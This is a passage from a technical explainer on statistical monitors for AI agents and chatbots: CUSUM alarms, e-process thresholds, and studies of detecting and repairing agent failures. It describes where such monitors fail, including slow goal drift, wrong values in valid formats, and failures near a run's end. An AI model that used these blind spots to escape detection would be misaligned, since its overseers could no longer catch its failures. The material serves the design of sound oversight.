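| 3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 (alarm) | 5.8 (alarm) |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.9 | | |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.2 (alarm) | | |

At φ = 0.5, the total peaks at 2 and the alarm doesn't go off. A deviation of this size sets off the alarm only if φ is at least about 0.78, which corresponds to a half-life of nearly three turns. But a deviation of 6 sets it off on the first turn whatever φ is, so an alarm alone doesn't show that a deviation is persisting.

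According to a standard table in the documentation of SAS, a statistics package, these settings produce a false alarm from noise every 335 turns on average and catch a lasting shift of 2 standard deviations in an average of 3.3 turns. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to one every 931 turns, but catching the same shift then takes 4.0 turns. An operator with 1,000 conversations a day, each 20 turns long, would get up to about 60 false alarms a day at a threshold of 4, or 21 at 5.

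The best allowance is half the size of the shift that the operator most wants to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). The common default allowance, k = 0.5, is therefore tuned to shifts of 1 standard deviation. For a shift of 2 standard deviations, k = 1 with a threshold of 2.5 is slightly faster (3.25 turns) and gives less than half as many false alarms. But it is slower to catch small shifts, taking 68 turns instead of 27 for a lasting shift of half a standard deviation.

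### Why carry-over causes false alarms

The SAS figures assume that healthy scores are independent from turn to turn. In a real conversation, some of each random fluctuation may carry over to the next turn, so high scores come in runs and the total climbs further before it falls. If half of each fluctuation carries over (φ = 0.5), the variance of a long sum of scores triples. By a rough calculation, false alarms would then be perhaps ten times as frequent. *Optimization design of the CUSUM and EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes* describes the usual remedy, adjusting the alarm's limits.

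Another remedy is to subtract the expected carry-over. If φ is normally 0.5, the operator can run the alarm on Z(t) − 0.5Z(t−1), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A deviation that fades at the normal rate then registers only at the turn where it begins. One that persists at φ = 1 keeps registering, though the alarm takes five turns to sound instead of three. This method makes the alarm respond to unusually slow recovery, but it requires a good estimate of the normal φ, which is rarely possible to get from short conversations.

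### Alarms that stay valid however often one looks

Checking a run repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 independent turns, goes off at least once in 64% of runs that have no deviation.

An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, on healthy runs, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the operator decides to stop. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 1/α on a healthy run is at most α, so a threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

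For example, suppose a judge model flags 40% of turns in runs that end in failure and 10% of turns in runs that succeed, independently at each turn. A flag is four times as likely in a failing run, so it multiplies the evidence by 4. An unflagged turn multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. These factors average 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1 in successful runs, as required. Three flags in a row take the evidence to 4, 16 and 64, which sets off the alarm at the third turn. One flag followed by three unflagged turns takes it to 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2.

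Real scores depend on one another in unknown ways. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, therefore train a classifier for each step that estimates the chance of success, g, from all the scores so far. If a share π of runs normally succeed, the evidence is

M(t) = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

If 80% of runs normally succeed and the classifier now gives this run a 20% chance of success, the evidence is 4 × 4 = 16, still below the threshold of 20.

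The guarantee at 1/α holds only if these estimates are exact, so Sadhuka and colleagues also show how to set a threshold from data. They take successful runs that the classifiers didn't train on, record the highest value of M in each, and set the threshold near the top of those values. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest value recorded. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 runs. The same procedure works for any score that uses only the turns so far, including a CUSUM total. The resulting threshold also allows for normal carry-over, because the successful runs contain it.

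The threshold remains valid only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to a model's replies, tools create feedback, and companies update their models. Xie argues that when an alarm shows the system has changed, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and calibrate again.

The threshold 1/α can also give a much weaker guarantee. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to monitor one endless stream of data for a change. There, it guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm, which is only 20 observations at α = 5%. The method worked with as few as 30 calibration examples, but it assumes independent observations, so it suits a stream of separate conversations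 better than the turns within one.

### What monitors catch in practice

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a CUSUM monitor on 2,823 agent runs, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text features, token uncertainty and actions, then adds up how far the actual steps differ from its predictions. In example traces with planted faults, it raised an alarm one step after the fault began.

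Its success varied with the kind of fault. It caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five datasets but missed slow goal drift, in which each step looks normal given the one before.

The monitor also needs time to detect a failure. On a benchmark from another project, with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 5% of failures. In 61% of the failed runs, the agent had three steps or fewer left once the failure began. The monitor caught 51% of the 53 failures that began with at least nine steps left. A monitor that accumulates evidence is thus best suited to deviations that persist for many turns.

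Dubey compared the monitor with simple programs that recompute the agent's stated total from its tool results and check that it made every required tool call.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the programs after looking at failures in these same runs, so a further 120 runs are a fairer test. In those, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Such programs work only where a calculation can settle whether the agent is right, so they couldn't detect that the support bot has become too chatty.

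The monitor's false-alarm rate of 17% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the monitor catches 54 of the 100 failures and raises about 1,680 false alarms. The survival-based warning described earlier has the same weakness.

A monitor may also need recalibrating for each model. When Dubey calibrated one on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs, and its scores separated failing runs from healthy ones no better than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's runs, it scored a random failing run higher than a random healthy one 88.5% of the time.

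A fault in an agent's context may not change its behaviour until the agent uses the faulty information, so a behavioural monitor can miss it until then. Dubey instead checks each tool result as it arrives, to see whether it has a form that the tool can produce. This check caught 46% of the corruptions planted in the agent's context and raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault. The check would still miss a wrong value in the right format, such as an incorrect purchase date.

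### What to do after an alarm

Dubey also tested whether an agent could recover from a caught failure. The software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue. The table shows results for 55 failed runs, averaged over three attempts.

| After going back | Runs recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Try again | 16% |
| Try again, with an instruction to check the work | 36% |
| The same, and name the check that failed | 45% |
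| The same, and give the values found | 36% |

Trying again sometimes works because the agent samples a different reply, so the 16% is the right baseline. Telling the agent which check failed was the only method that clearly beat that baseline after a correction for testing five methods. Over all 120 runs, it raised task success from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail. This reminder is more specific than repeating the original instructions, and it helped even without giving the agent the corrected values.

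In a smaller test of 25 runs, retrying fixed four of five cases of goal drift. It didn't fix runs where the tool was broken, because the agent got the same bad result again. In those runs, the alarm was useful mainly for stopping the run early.

### A single threshold or accumulated evidence

Waiting to accumulate evidence before raising an alarm may not be worthwhile. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared e-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a calibrated threshold. They tested both on step-by-step mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, on single harmful replies, and on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

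In mathematics, e-valuator caught more wrong solutions, but the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. The simple monitor was also earlier on the other two datasets. However, each monitor's delay was measured only on the failures that monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases could look fast.

False-alarm rates stayed within their limits except on Mistral, where e-valuator with the theoretical 1/α threshold exceeded its 5% and 10% limits. The version calibrated on successful runs stayed within both limits, which supports using the calibrated threshold when a classifier has to estimate the evidence.

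The quality of the score mattered more than the alarm rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful cases among the single replies, using a scoring model trained for exactly this task. With a general safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of harmful cases in the multi-turn conversations. In the Mistral test, replacing the scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities cut detection from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

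The simple monitor reacts to one bad score, so it responds the same way to an odd reply whose effect would have faded and to the start of a lasting problem. An operator could use it where a single bad reply does harm and use CUSUM for gradual changes in tone or goals.

### Could slower recovery give a warning?

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to predict sudden collapses from critical slowing down, a pattern in which some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the toy rule, this corresponds to φ rising towards 1. Each score then resembles the previous one more closely, and fluctuations accumulate. If the noise added at each turn has variance 1, the score's variance is 1/(1 − φ²).

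| φ | Half-life in turns | Variance of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

An operator might therefore watch for rising variance or rising correlation between neighbouring turns, even while the average score looks normal.

Many breaks would give no such warning. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) lists five ways for a system to tip, and the classical warning signs apply to only one, in which conditions change slowly until the stable state disappears. The other four are random fluctuations, a displacement into another basin, conditions that change too fast, and a sudden shock. A manipulative message or a broken tool is a shock, and can start runaway growth even where small deviations fade quickly.

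Even when slowing occurs, it may not predict much. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied honeybee colonies. Its mathematical models of colony collapse showed slowing, but detecting it took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the expected trends appeared but only poorly distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and falling average temperature did slightly better. The paper also reviews earlier work, which includes false alarms in systems that never tipped and missed warnings when noise or sudden changes hid the signal.

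Conversations are short, which makes the problem worse. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the operator estimates it from 20 turns before the change and 20 after, the random error in the estimated rise is about as large as the rise itself.

Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, has tested the idea on conversations between people. In the underlying theory, two speakers keep repairing misunderstandings as long as each expects the other to do so. If q is the chance that a speaker attempts a repair, then

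q(t+1) = σ(β(αq(t) − κ))

where α is the benefit of repair, β is how strongly speakers respond to benefits and costs, κ is the cost of trying, and σ converts any number into a probability. When αβ is above 4, repair can collapse suddenly. With α = 2 and β = 4, it collapses when the cost rises above 1.27 and returns only when the cost falls below 0.73. Just before the collapse, the growth factor for small changes in q approaches 1.

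In 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, three measures fluctuated more when the discussion later turned hostile: differences in the speakers' words, differences in the emotions attached to shared words, and attempts at repair. The effects were small. If the measures are roughly bell-shaped, a random discussion that turned hostile would fluctuate more than a random one that stayed civil about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results on another 1,169 conversations were mixed. The emotional measure also couldn't serve as a live warning, because it uses later turns of the same conversation.

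There seems to be no equivalent test on chatbots. An experimenter could run one without waiting for natural fluctuations by copying a conversation at turns 10, 20 and 30, injecting the same small deviation into each copy, and measuring how fast it fades. If recovery is slower at later turns, the experimenter could then check whether it slows more in conversations that eventually break down.

### A reporting standard for recovery tests

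A company could measure recovery before releasing an agent, but the claim "the agent recovers from errors" means little without the test conditions. A useful report would cover at least six items. The example is an invented test of the support bot.

| Item | What to report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection | Content, source, turn, and immediate effect on the score | At turn 5, a wrong reply sampled from the bot itself, giving customers 90 days to return a product instead of 30 |
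| Memory rule | What the agent keeps, cuts or summarises, and any files it can reopen | Full history, no compaction, no external files |
| Sampling settings | Model version, temperature, and how runs share random draws | The release version at temperature 0.8, with separate draws |
| Chance divergence | Differences between uninjected runs at every scored turn | At turn 25, exactly one bot gives a wrong period in 5% of control pairs |
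| Horizon | Number of turns after the injection, and how many runs ended early | 20 turns, with no early endings |
| Endpoint | The score and the definition of recovery, both chosen in advance | The bot states the correct period when asked in a copy of the conversation |

For every scored turn, the company should subtract the divergence expected by chance and report the net effect, its uncertainty and the number of independent conversations. It should also count injections that had no effect and state whether the user's messages were live or replayed.

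The length of the test has to suit the task. A 20-turn test can reveal a half-life of five turns, but not a fault that first affects the agent's work at turn 40. If the deployed agent will summarise its history, the test should continue past at least one summary.

The company can then run its planned alarm on the same conversations. The injected runs show what share of lasting deviations the alarm catches and how many turns it takes to catch them, and the control runs show how often it gives a false alarm.
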